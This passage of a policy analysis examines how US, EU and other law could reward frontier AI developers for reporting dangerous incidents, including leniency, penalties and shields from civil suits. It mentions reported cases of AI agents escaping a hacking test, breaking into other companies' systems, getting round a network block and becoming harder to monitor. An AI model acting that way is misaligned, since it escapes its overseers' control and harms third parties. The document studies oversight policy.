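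Because the penalties accrue daily, a standard discount would be enough to make reporting cheaper than silence, leaving civil suits aside, even for an event that outsiders are very unlikely to discover. Suppose that a large developer broke its own framework by running a hacking test for 40 days without a promised safeguard, and that an agent escaped. Reporting on time would reveal the breach, for which the company could owe up to $40 million. If it said nothing for a year, it could owe about $400 million for the breach and the missing report together. At a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the expected penalty for silence would be $20 million, so without a discount silence would be cheaper. A discount of 50 per cent would make the two choices about equal, and one of 75 per cent, the Justice Department's largest partial reduction, would cut the cost of reporting to $10 million. California's fines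 would require a discount of 90 per cent.

However, the Act does not reduce a penalty because the developer reported, or bar anyone from using the report as evidence. The Under Secretary must restrict access to reports to staff who need to see them, which protects trade secrets more than it protects the company from a lawsuit. Developers get a good-faith defence, but only for mistakes in the reports they publish about new models. Verification organisations get stronger protections. They would be immune from suits over catastrophic harm unless they committed wilful misconduct, and their assessments would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The bill gives neither protection to a developer's incident report.

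The Attorney General could partly fill the gap without Congress by extending the Justice Department's criminal policy to the Act's civil penalties. That policy rewards only voluntary disclosure, but the Act requires the report. The Attorney General would therefore have to give credit for admitting the broken safeguard, even though the company had to report the escape that exposed it.

### Emergency orders and the override of state law

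The Act gives its strongest power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Each order must state what would end it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

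One clause makes these orders the only way any federal body, including the President, may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary accepted a developer's repair and issued no order, no other agency could step in on that ground. Developers have reason to want this. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* mentions that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But the Secretary would not have promised leniency and could still issue an order the following month. The power to stop a launch may also deter developers from making the reports that would trigger its use.

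The Act also overrides state laws that place new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. A developer would then face one reporting duty instead of several. But suits under general law, like California's against OpenAI, could still go ahead.

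States could also sue under the federal Act, and the Act's rule against duplicate suits would work badly for a company seeking leniency. If the US Attorney General sues over a violation, a state's suit over the same violation must wait, and it may resume if a court dismisses the federal case without deciding the merits. If the Attorney General decides not to sue, the Act does not prevent states from suing. A developer that wanted protection from state suits would do better to have the federal government sue it and settle than to receive a declination.

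*Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, also points out that no clause ties the bill's override of state law to its federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, for example as compelled speech, the override might survive alone. Neither level of government could then penalise a developer for failing to disclose, so neither would have a penalty to waive.

Trahan is rewriting the bill. A summary she released on 19 November would turn the override into a floor, overriding only state laws less protective than the Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still unreleased ten days later. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. A floor gives the public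 more protection if Congress writes weak rules. It also means more officials would have to honour a promise of leniency, because a developer that satisfied the federal government might still owe a penalty in each state with a stricter law.

### The other bills

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Covered companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

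Those figures are large enough to matter to any developer, but the bill would miss most of the events that a disclosure bargain is meant to cover. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Neither news account mentions any credit for a company that reports. The bill may also conflict with the FRONTIER Act, whose exclusivity clause appears to make a Homeland Security shutdown order unenforceable if it rests on imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both as drafted, a developer might not know which department could promise not to shut down its model.

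Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November. The Act would combine incident reporting with civil penalties and emergency authority, and would let states adopt stronger rules. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes no credit for reporting. The sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text, so a credit clause would be easier to add to this bill than to one that already has supporters and opponents.

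Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators to tell the department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, DC, that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other federal agency could suspend a model. A promise from the department not to go to court would therefore be worth more to a developer than one under the FRONTIER Act, whose clause covers only one ground for intervention. But the government would have less to bargain with, because few cases would meet the threshold. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable"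 but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts notes that the draft would override some state laws, and does not mention any reduction in penalties for a developer that reports.

| Proposal | Who would receive reports | Main powers | Credit or protection for the developer's report | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Fines of up to $1m a day, emergency orders | No credit, confidential handling only | In House committees, Trahan revising it |
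| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Shutdown orders, fines of up to $20m a day | None reported | In a House committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Not announced | Civil penalties, emergency authority | None announced | Outline only |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | Suspension by court order | None reported | Private draft |

Two other House bills would involve more federal bodies. Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act would generally require developers to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before releasing a model. The agency could speed up or delay a release, and a developer might value a quicker release more than a waived fine, which the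 agency would be unable to offer.

All these bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Lieu wants a vote on his bill before then. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to push for rules on frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain because a Republican president can veto them.

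### Which body comes closest

Of the existing authorities, the Justice Department comes closest to being able to offer effective leniency. It has published its terms and applied them, so a company can rely on them with some confidence. But it has no offence to charge that covers a model's unprompted behaviour. Its leniency is therefore most useful to a developer that has already lied to customers or investors about that behaviour. State attorneys general can penalise a developer for breaking its safety framework without proving that anyone intended harm, but the fines are too small for a discount to persuade a company with billions in revenue to disclose.

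The FRONTIER Act would combine a fault that prosecutors can prove from the developer's own framework with a penalty that grows every day. It would also send reports to a body with the technical knowledge that the Justice Department and most state attorneys general lack. To make a bargain possible, Congress would have to let the Under Secretary certify that a developer had reported promptly and candidly, set the resulting penalty reduction, and bind the US Attorney General and the states to it. The bill would also need to accept voluntary reports of near misses, since its channel for developers takes only critical safety incidents and periodic risk summaries. The clause binding the states would be the hardest to pass, because Trahan's revision moves towards giving states more freedom to act, and many supporters of strong AI rules trust state attorneys general more than they trust a federal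 official who answers to the President.

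## Leniency in the European Union and other jurisdictions

The European Commission already combines the roles that the American bills divide among several officials. Under the EU's AI Act, its AI Office receives incident reports from the developers of the most capable general-purpose models and investigates them, and the Commission decides any fine, a power it gained on 2 August 2026. That makes the EU the best existing test of whether developers will report to an authority that could punish or forgive them.

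### The duty to report and its deadlines

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission endorsed in 2025, sets the deadlines. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer must report within two days if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, says the longest deadline is 15 days. The developer must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, submit a final report within 60 days of resolving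 it, and keep the records for at least five years.

Most leading Western developers signed the Code, but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

The Code fits the incidents of 2026 better than the Act does. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, whereas the Code sets a separate reporting deadline for them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Code's reporting commitments cover a model's whole life, including the period before release. The Act may not cover that period, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on an unreleased research model. They reached the real world, but OpenAI had not planned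 a real-world test, so the exemption may still apply.

Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers were disputing the scope of the EU AI Act. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The agent that got round its network block a month before launch would be even harder to bring under the Act, because its developer had not released the model and nobody was harmed.

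### What reduces a fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the Act's rules. Negligence is much easier to prove than the intent that American hacking law requires. A developer that ran a hacking test in a badly sealed environment may have negligently failed to control a systemic risk, and so have a violation to confess, even if nobody meant its agents to attack anyone.

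In setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, along with any commitments the developer made under the Code. Article 101 does not mention prompt reporting, confession or cooperation, and neither does *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for these fines.

Adherence to the Code counts in a developer's favour, though nobody has published how much. Under the Commission's guidelines, signing creates no "presumption of conformity", but the AI Office may "favourably take into account" Code commitments when it assesses a fine, according to PYMNTS. Signing may also help before a fine is considered. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, while other developers may face more requests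 for information.

Prompt reporting can therefore lower a fine only indirectly. Failing to report an incident is an infringement that presumably lasts until the developer reports it, so reporting earlier shortens the infringement. A signatory that meets the Code's deadlines can also show that it kept its commitments. But a company's lawyers could not express either benefit as a percentage reduction in the fine, so they would struggle to use it when advising the company to disclose.

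The European Commission has offered cartel members clearer terms for cooperating since 1996. Under its 2006 leniency notice, the first company to provide decisive evidence pays no fine. The second gets 30 to 50 per cent off, the third 20 to 30 per cent, and later ones up to 20 per cent. The Commission has also rewarded cooperation outside cartel cases. In 2018 it halved the clothing company Guess's fine for restricting its retailers' online sales, because Guess had cooperated beyond its legal duty.

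The Commission wrote its cartel leniency notice without new legislation. It could probably write a similar notice for the AI Act, because Article 101 of the Act says that it "may" impose fines. EU courts hold the Commission to its published notices, so a developer could rely on such a notice more than on the US Justice Department's policy, which companies cannot enforce.

### The effect of a $1.5 billion fine

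The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. California's maximum fine is $1 million, or about 11 minutes' revenue for the same developer.

In the earlier calculation, with a $1 million fine and an even chance of paying $50 million in damages after disclosure, credit could change the developer's decision only if the probability of detection was close to 50 per cent. If the fine is $1.5 billion instead, full credit changes the decision at any probability of detection between about 2 and 98 per cent.

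If the probability of detection is 20 per cent, the developer would still need a discount of at least 81 per cent for disclosure to cost no more than silence. Silence has an expected cost of $310 million. Disclosure costs $25 million if the Commission waives the whole fine and $400 million if it waives three-quarters of it.

Few lawyers would expect the maximum fine for one late report. If they expected a fine of $50 million, silence would have an expected cost of $20 million at the same probability of detection. Disclosure would cost $25 million even with a full waiver, so the developer would keep quiet. The Commission's first fines will therefore strongly affect the value of any leniency it later offers.

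Concealment also remains risky for years. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct is continuing, that period starts when the conduct ends. Each request for information in the investigation restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years. If a concealed incident had a 5 per cent chance of being discovered each year, the chance of discovery would be about 23 per cent over five years and 40 per cent over ten.

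### How the Commission has used its powers

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before it could fine them. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after discovering it, so it must have contacted the Commission within about a day, well inside the Code's five-day limit.

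This is a better result than any American reporting law achieved in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's earlier survey had found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. But both companies were about to publish anyway, so the notifications are little evidence of whether they would report something they hoped to keep secret.

The Commission issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and the other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents that the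 AI Office judged insufficient. The two companies evidently received formal requests even though they had volunteered documents.

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, which occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

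Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the questions to reporters in Lisbon. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Leniency cannot induce a developer to report something it has not noticed.

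The Commission's questions may work better than a discount on fines. A developer that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can be fined up to 3 per cent of its turnover. A developer that hides an incident the Act may not cover risks little until the Commission asks about it. After that, a false answer with a 5 per cent chance of being discovered carries an expected fine of up to $75 million for a company with a $50 billion turnover. The Commission could put the same question to every developer each quarter. So far it has sent its detailed questions only to two companies that had already disclosed incidents, and not to any developer that has kept quiet.

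If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. Its July regulation lets it demand any access that the developer's own employees have, including to the weights and the computers that run the model. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. METR's investigators had no comparable powers at OpenAI. When the Commission appoints outside experts, however, it must consider their contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months, which may count against the evaluators who know the developers best.

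The regulation also allows emergency measures before any formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, urges the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and market removal, and objects that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. On 24 November Uuk still described the Commission as gathering information. GovAI points out that even a fully enforced regime would not require an independent investigation of an incident or require developers to routinely share its lessons with each other.

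### Britain, Australia and China

Britain's AI Security Institute can test models with developers' agreement and publish what it finds, but it cannot fine anyone, so it has no penalty to waive. Its role resembles NASA's in the aviation scheme, but Britain has no equivalent of the FAA for frontier models. If an agent broke into a British company's systems, the police could investigate under the Computer Misuse Act, and the Institute could not promise the developer that they would not.

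In Australia, Parliament questioned OpenAI after a late notification that its models had taken non-public data from government websites. A parliamentary committee cannot reduce a penalty, but its witnesses get some protection because the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 bars Australian courts from drawing inferences from their evidence, which amounts to a use restriction. The Act does not bind American courts, and anyone can read the transcript of a public hearing.

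China's reporting rules are mandatory but mostly concern content. The Future of Life Institute notes that rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, retrain their models where necessary and report the matter to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media require them to keep records. The Institute observes that the 2023 rules on generative AI have no direct connection to catastrophic risks, so a Chinese developer whose agent escaped a test might not have to report the escape under them.

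China has a general form of cooperation credit. Its Administrative Penalty Law requires an agency to lighten or reduce the penalty for an offender who confesses to a violation the agency did not know about. In principle this covers breaches of the AI rules, but it would not reward a developer for disclosing dangerous model behaviour that breaks no rule.

### Whether a report in Brussels stays there

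A developer that reports to the Commission must also consider who else could obtain the report. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential information. Arnold and Llerena point out that the article also lets these bodies share information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Both want the United States and its allies to exchange more information. Confidentiality protects a developer less than a restriction on use would, because a prosecutor who may not publish a report can still use it to decide where to investigate.

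American authorities may not need such an agreement, because the confidentiality rules bind the Commission and the developer keeps its own copy of what it submitted. A US court can order a company to produce documents even when foreign law forbids it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Aérospatiale* (1987). California's attorney general could ask OpenAI for everything it has sent to Brussels.

In cartel cases, the Commission lets companies confess orally at its offices, where officials record the statement, so the company has no written confession that American plaintiffs could demand. The July regulation on AI investigations instead requires companies to send information digitally and sign their documents electronically. A company that volunteers documents for fining proceedings also agrees that the Commission may show them to the accused developer. If those documents describe a fault in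 a rival's model, the rival's outside lawyers could read them, but could use them only in proceedings under the AI Act.

Disclosure in one jurisdiction also limits what a developer can withhold in another. OpenAI now has to give the Commission the same count of incidents it gave California, or explain the difference, since a misleading answer could bring a fine. A developer that reports to the Commission could also lose its credit from the US Justice Department if American prosecutors learned of the matter before the developer told them.

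Suppose an incident would bring a $150 million fine in Europe and $100 million in penalties and damages in the United States, and has a 5 per cent chance of becoming known if the developer stays silent. Staying silent would then cost an expected $12.5 million. Even if the Commission waived its entire fine, reporting would be cheaper only if it had less than a 12.5 per cent chance of leading to the American penalties and damages.

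## Protection from civil suits

Authorities in Brussels or Washington can waive their own penalties, but not the claims of private plaintiffs. If an AI agent damages a company's systems, the company can sue the developer for its losses. Customers can sue if the product was less safe than the developer claimed. Shareholders can sue if the developer hid a fault that later reduced the value of their shares.

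The developer whose agent got round a network block a month before launch has harmed nobody, so none of these people has much of a claim when it reports. But if it launches the model and the same behaviour wipes a customer's database a year later, the customer's lawyers would badly want the report, because it shows that the developer knew of the fault before it sold the product.

### How a report reaches a plaintiff

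A plaintiff first has to learn that the event happened. If the developer reported it to a public agency, anyone can request a copy of the report under the federal Freedom of Information Act or a state equivalent, though the agency can withhold it if an exemption applies. Journalists often make such requests, and a news story can alert victims who had noticed nothing.

During discovery in a lawsuit, a court can make each side hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Federal rules allow discovery of almost anything that is relevant to the case and not legally privileged. An exemption from public-records law does not prevent this, because the plaintiff asks the company for its own copy of the report. The same request can cover the agent logs, staff messages and drafts of the report.

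The hearsay rule keeps many out-of-court statements out of a trial, but it does not stop a plaintiff from using a company's own statements against it. The report is most useful to a plaintiff as proof of what the company knew. Many states allow punitive damages, which go beyond the plaintiff's loss, only if the defendant consciously disregarded a danger. Shareholders who allege securities fraud must show that executives misled them knowingly or recklessly. A report that predates the sale or the misleading statement is strong evidence of either state of mind.

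Cooperation can also expose privileged documents. The Justice Department asks for facts and does not require a company to hand over its lawyers' notes, but a company that hands them over to earn credit usually cannot withhold them from private plaintiffs afterwards. The federal appeals court that covers California took this view in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), as have most other federal appeals courts.

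Federal evidence rules generally prevent plaintiffs from using a developer's later repair of its model to prove negligence, but they do not give the same protection to a report explaining why the repair was necessary.

### Five kinds of protection

Legislatures have protected reports in five main ways, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Protection | What it stops | What a plaintiff can still do | Example |
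|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Officials revealing the report | Request it under public-records law, or get it from the company in discovery | Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to leak business secrets |
| Public-records exemption | The public getting a copy from the agency | Get it from the company in discovery | California's SB 53 |
| Use restriction or evidentiary privilege | Plaintiffs using the report in court | Prove the same facts from logs and witnesses | Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 |
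| Cap on damages | Awards above a limit | Recover up to the limit | ACPERA, for antitrust leniency applicants |
| Full immunity | The lawsuit | Sue only if an exception applies | PREP Act of 2005, for makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products |

Use restrictions differ in how much they cover. Federal law prevents plaintiffs in a damages suit from using any part of the National Transportation Safety Board's report on an accident. In practice, courts exclude the Board's conclusions about the cause but admit the investigators' factual findings. A crash victim's lawyers can therefore use the measurements of the wreckage but must prove the cause themselves.

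If a hospital reports a medical error to a "patient safety organisation", a body that the government has listed for this purpose, the Patient Safety Act prevents a patient who sues from obtaining or using the report. The patient can still obtain their medical records. A criminal court can obtain the report only if a judge reads it in private and finds that it contains important evidence of a crime and that this evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

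The most thorough protection for a company's incident report comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* sets out its terms. Reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and are exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws. Filing one does not waive any privilege, and nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a required report. Courts and regulators may not receive the report in evidence, and plaintiffs cannot obtain it in discovery. The same protections cover drafts and other records the company created solely to prepare it. Regulators generally cannot base enforcement on information they obtained only through the report, unless they accept these reports in place of ones they require themselves. Prosecutors may use the information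 to pursue a crime arising from the incident.

The Act leaves every other record open to discovery, so a plaintiff could still demand a developer's agent logs, which exist whether or not it files a report. The Act is also written for companies that suffer an incident, so it would fit OpenAI's report on its compromised Artifactory service better than a report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mandatory reporting has not begun. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule that will start it was under White House review in October and will probably take effect in early 2027.

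### Why barring the report from court may not be enough

In the earlier calculation, q was the chance that disclosure leads to civil damages and L was the size of those damages, $50 million. For a victim that has noticed nothing, q is the chance that the victim learns of the event because the developer reported it, multiplied by the chance that it then wins. Suppose that these are 0.8 and 0.6 without protection. A use restriction might reduce the chance of winning only to 0.5, because a victim that knows what to ask for can get the logs in discovery. Confidentiality combined with a public-records exemption might reduce the chance of learning about the event to 0.2.

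| Protection | Victim learns of the event | Victim then wins | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.6 | $24m |
| Use restriction | 0.8 | 0.5 | $20m |
| Confidentiality and records exemption | 0.2 | 0.6 | $6m |
| All of these | 0.2 | 0.5 | $5m |

The expected cost of concealing the event was $10.2 million. On these figures, a use restriction alone would not persuade the developer to report, even if the authority forgave the whole fine. Secrecy would, but only because the victim would not learn that it had a claim. A hospital's situation differs because a patient usually knows that an operation went badly and already has the medical records, so the privilege hides the hospital's analysis but seldom the injury. An organisation may not know that an AI agent has entered its systems, and two of the three victims in Anthropic's case did not.

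### The law on sharing cyber-threat information

Another federal cybersecurity law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, already gives companies immunity for sharing "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's network address or a description of the flaw the attacker exploited. U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss any suit against a private company for sharing an indicator in the way the Act prescribes. The Act gives the same immunity for monitoring information systems.

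The immunity covers only monitoring and sharing. If OpenAI had shared the addresses its agents used, a customer could not have sued it for passing them on, but Hugging Face could still have sued over the break-in. Federal law also bars states from using a shared indicator to regulate the sharer's "lawful activity", though California might argue that breaking into another company's servers is not lawful.

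The Act was in force at the start of December 2026, but only until 11 December. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not revive it until 12 November. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says that it lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, and warns that repeated short renewals make it hard for companies to plan around its protections. Information that a company shared before a lapse stays protected.

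The House has passed a ten-year renewal as part of the annual defence bill, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations want the final bill to keep the renewal. A vote to start debate on the Senate's version of the bill failed in July, and debate had still not begun. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Government funding runs out after 11 December. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another stopgap funding measure as apparently inevitable, and Congress could attach a short extension of the Act to it, as it has before.

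Congress has struggled to renew even this narrow immunity, although it has wide business support and doesn't leave the victims of an attack worse off. A shield for AI developers would leave victims worse off, so it would probably be harder to pass and to keep.

### What AI laws and bills offer

SB 53 goes no further than the second level of protection, the public-records exemption. Its text, as published in the legal database Counsel Stack, does not bar a plaintiff from obtaining incident reports in discovery or using them in court. The attorney general and the emergency services office may also send reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. California's exemption does not bind federal agencies, which would have to rely on exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act,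 such as the one for confidential business information, to withhold the reports.

From 2027 the emergency services office must also publish an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of incidents. Because there are so few frontier developers, the summary could still give a plaintiff's lawyer reason to investigate.

Another California law, SB 813, began with much stronger protection. The version introduced in 2025 would have given developers an affirmative defence against some civil claims if a private body approved by the attorney general had certified their systems, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A developer that proves an affirmative defence defeats the claim. An intermediate draft, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, offered only a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. A plaintiff could have overcome it with evidence, for instance that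 the developer had ignored a warning in its logs.

Neither protection appears in the official summary of the law as enacted in September. The law requires a state agency to set up a system for selecting independent verification organisations by the start of 2028. LegiScan's *CA SB813* describes an act that adds only one chapter to the Government Code, and the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework. A developer could still tell a jury that a verification organisation had assessed its model, but the jury could give that as little weight as it liked. Even the original defence would have rewarded certification, so a certified developer would have gained nothing more by reporting a fault.

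The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, comes closer to offering immunity in exchange for disclosure. According to PYMNTS, developers could claim immunity only if they published a model card and key design specifications, and only for use of their products by licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. The bill would also override state liability rules for those uses. Immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and the bill calls for developers to update their documentation within 30 days of discovering a significant failure.

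That deadline makes the RISE Act unusual, because a developer would keep its immunity only if it kept publishing unfavourable information about its model. But the bill concerns professionals who rely on a model's mistaken advice. It would not protect a developer whose agent broke into a stranger's network, because the stranger was not using the product.

OpenAI's June blueprint for federal legislation supports liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour. Khan notes that the blueprint states this as a single principle and leaves Congress to turn it into a workable standard, so OpenAI could still support narrower protection for reports.

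### Bills that would create new claims

Other bills would make it easier to sue developers. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let plaintiffs sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, so that a person harmed by one could sue as they could over a defective toy (Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). It would also create a federal right to sue and restrict unconscionable limits on liability (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AI LEAD Act*).

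New civil claims can discourage disclosure. If p is the probability that concealing an event ends in a judgment against the developer, and q is the probability that reporting it does, each extra $10 million of damages adds $10 million × p to the expected cost of concealment and $10 million × q to the expected cost of reporting. When p is 0.2 and q is 0.5, reporting becomes $3 million less attractive relative to concealment. The extra damages would encourage reporting only if p were greater than q.

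If Congress creates a new claim, it could use the same clause to reduce damages for a developer that promptly tells the victim and the government, much as ACPERA limits damages for antitrust leniency applicants. This would be simpler than protecting developers from the various existing state claims, though those claims would remain unless Congress overrode them. Trahan is also the FRONTIER Act's lead Democrat, so she could link the two bills, but nothing published so far suggests that she plans to.

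### The case against a shield

One objection to a shield is that it could leave victims uncompensated. If a website is hacked during a developer's test, full immunity would leave the people who run it to pay for the repairs, though they did not choose to take part. A rule that protects the report but leaves the underlying facts open to discovery meets most of this objection. Victims could still sue and demand the logs, and would lose access only to a report that might not otherwise exist.

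However, victims can't use a claim if they never hear of the event. The law could require developers to notify them, but in the example this would raise the first chance to 1. Even if the report were kept out of court, expected damages would then be 0.5 × $50 million, or $25 million, and the developer would stay silent.

Capping damages at the victim's actual loss can close that gap. If $20 million of the $50 million is actual loss and the rest is punitive, a developer protected by the cap would expect to pay 0.5 × $20 million, or $10 million, which is just below the $10.2 million cost of concealment. The victim would hear about the breach, could recover its whole loss and would give up only the punitive part. The cap would achieve little where nearly all of the damages were actual loss. In that case a public fund could pay the victim instead, as one does for some people injured by products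 that the PREP Act covers, but taxpayers would then bear a cost that the developer caused.

The objection that a shield weakens prevention is harder to dismiss. Kaplow and Shavell's rule, applied to damages, would preserve deterrence by making a developer that reports pay the damages it would expect to pay if it stayed silent. With a 20 per cent chance of exposure and damages of $50 million, the developer would pay $10 million. Victims would do no worse on average, but one that would have discovered the breach anyway would get $40 million less. With a 2 per cent chance of exposure, the payment would be only $1 million, and no legislature knows that chance well enough to set the right amount.

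A shield can also exclude recklessness, which preserves the full threat of liability for the worst conduct, such as continuing a test after staff know that an agent has got into somebody else's system. But a plaintiff can allege recklessness in almost any case and may need discovery to support the allegation. Lawyers could argue for years over whether OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its test continue after a security alert was reckless or merely careless. A developer deciding whether to report would have to assume that the shield might fail.

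Excluding unrepaired faults from protection works better, particularly before launch. A developer could not report a fault, sell the model without fixing it and keep its protection. The developer can also meet the condition even if retraining does not demonstrably work, by delaying the release, restricting the model's tools or withdrawing it. The exclusion does little about incidents that have already harmed somebody, because repairing the model afterwards does not undo the harm.

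Critics also worry that developers could gain protection by filing trivial reports. If a report secured immunity for the event it described, company lawyers would file vague notices about every odd test run and produce the relevant one when somebody sued. Excluding recklessness or unrepaired faults from the immunity would not prevent this, but protecting only the report would, because a vague notice would then gain the company almost nothing.

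Developers might still try to keep existing evidence out of lawsuits by putting it in a protected report, much as hospitals have tried to do under the Patient Safety Act. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that the Act's privilege did not cover incident records that state law already required the hospital to keep. CIRCIA guards against this by protecting only documents that a company created solely for the report. If a legislature does cap damages, it can limit the cap to facts stated in the report and withdraw it if the developer left out something important that it knew.

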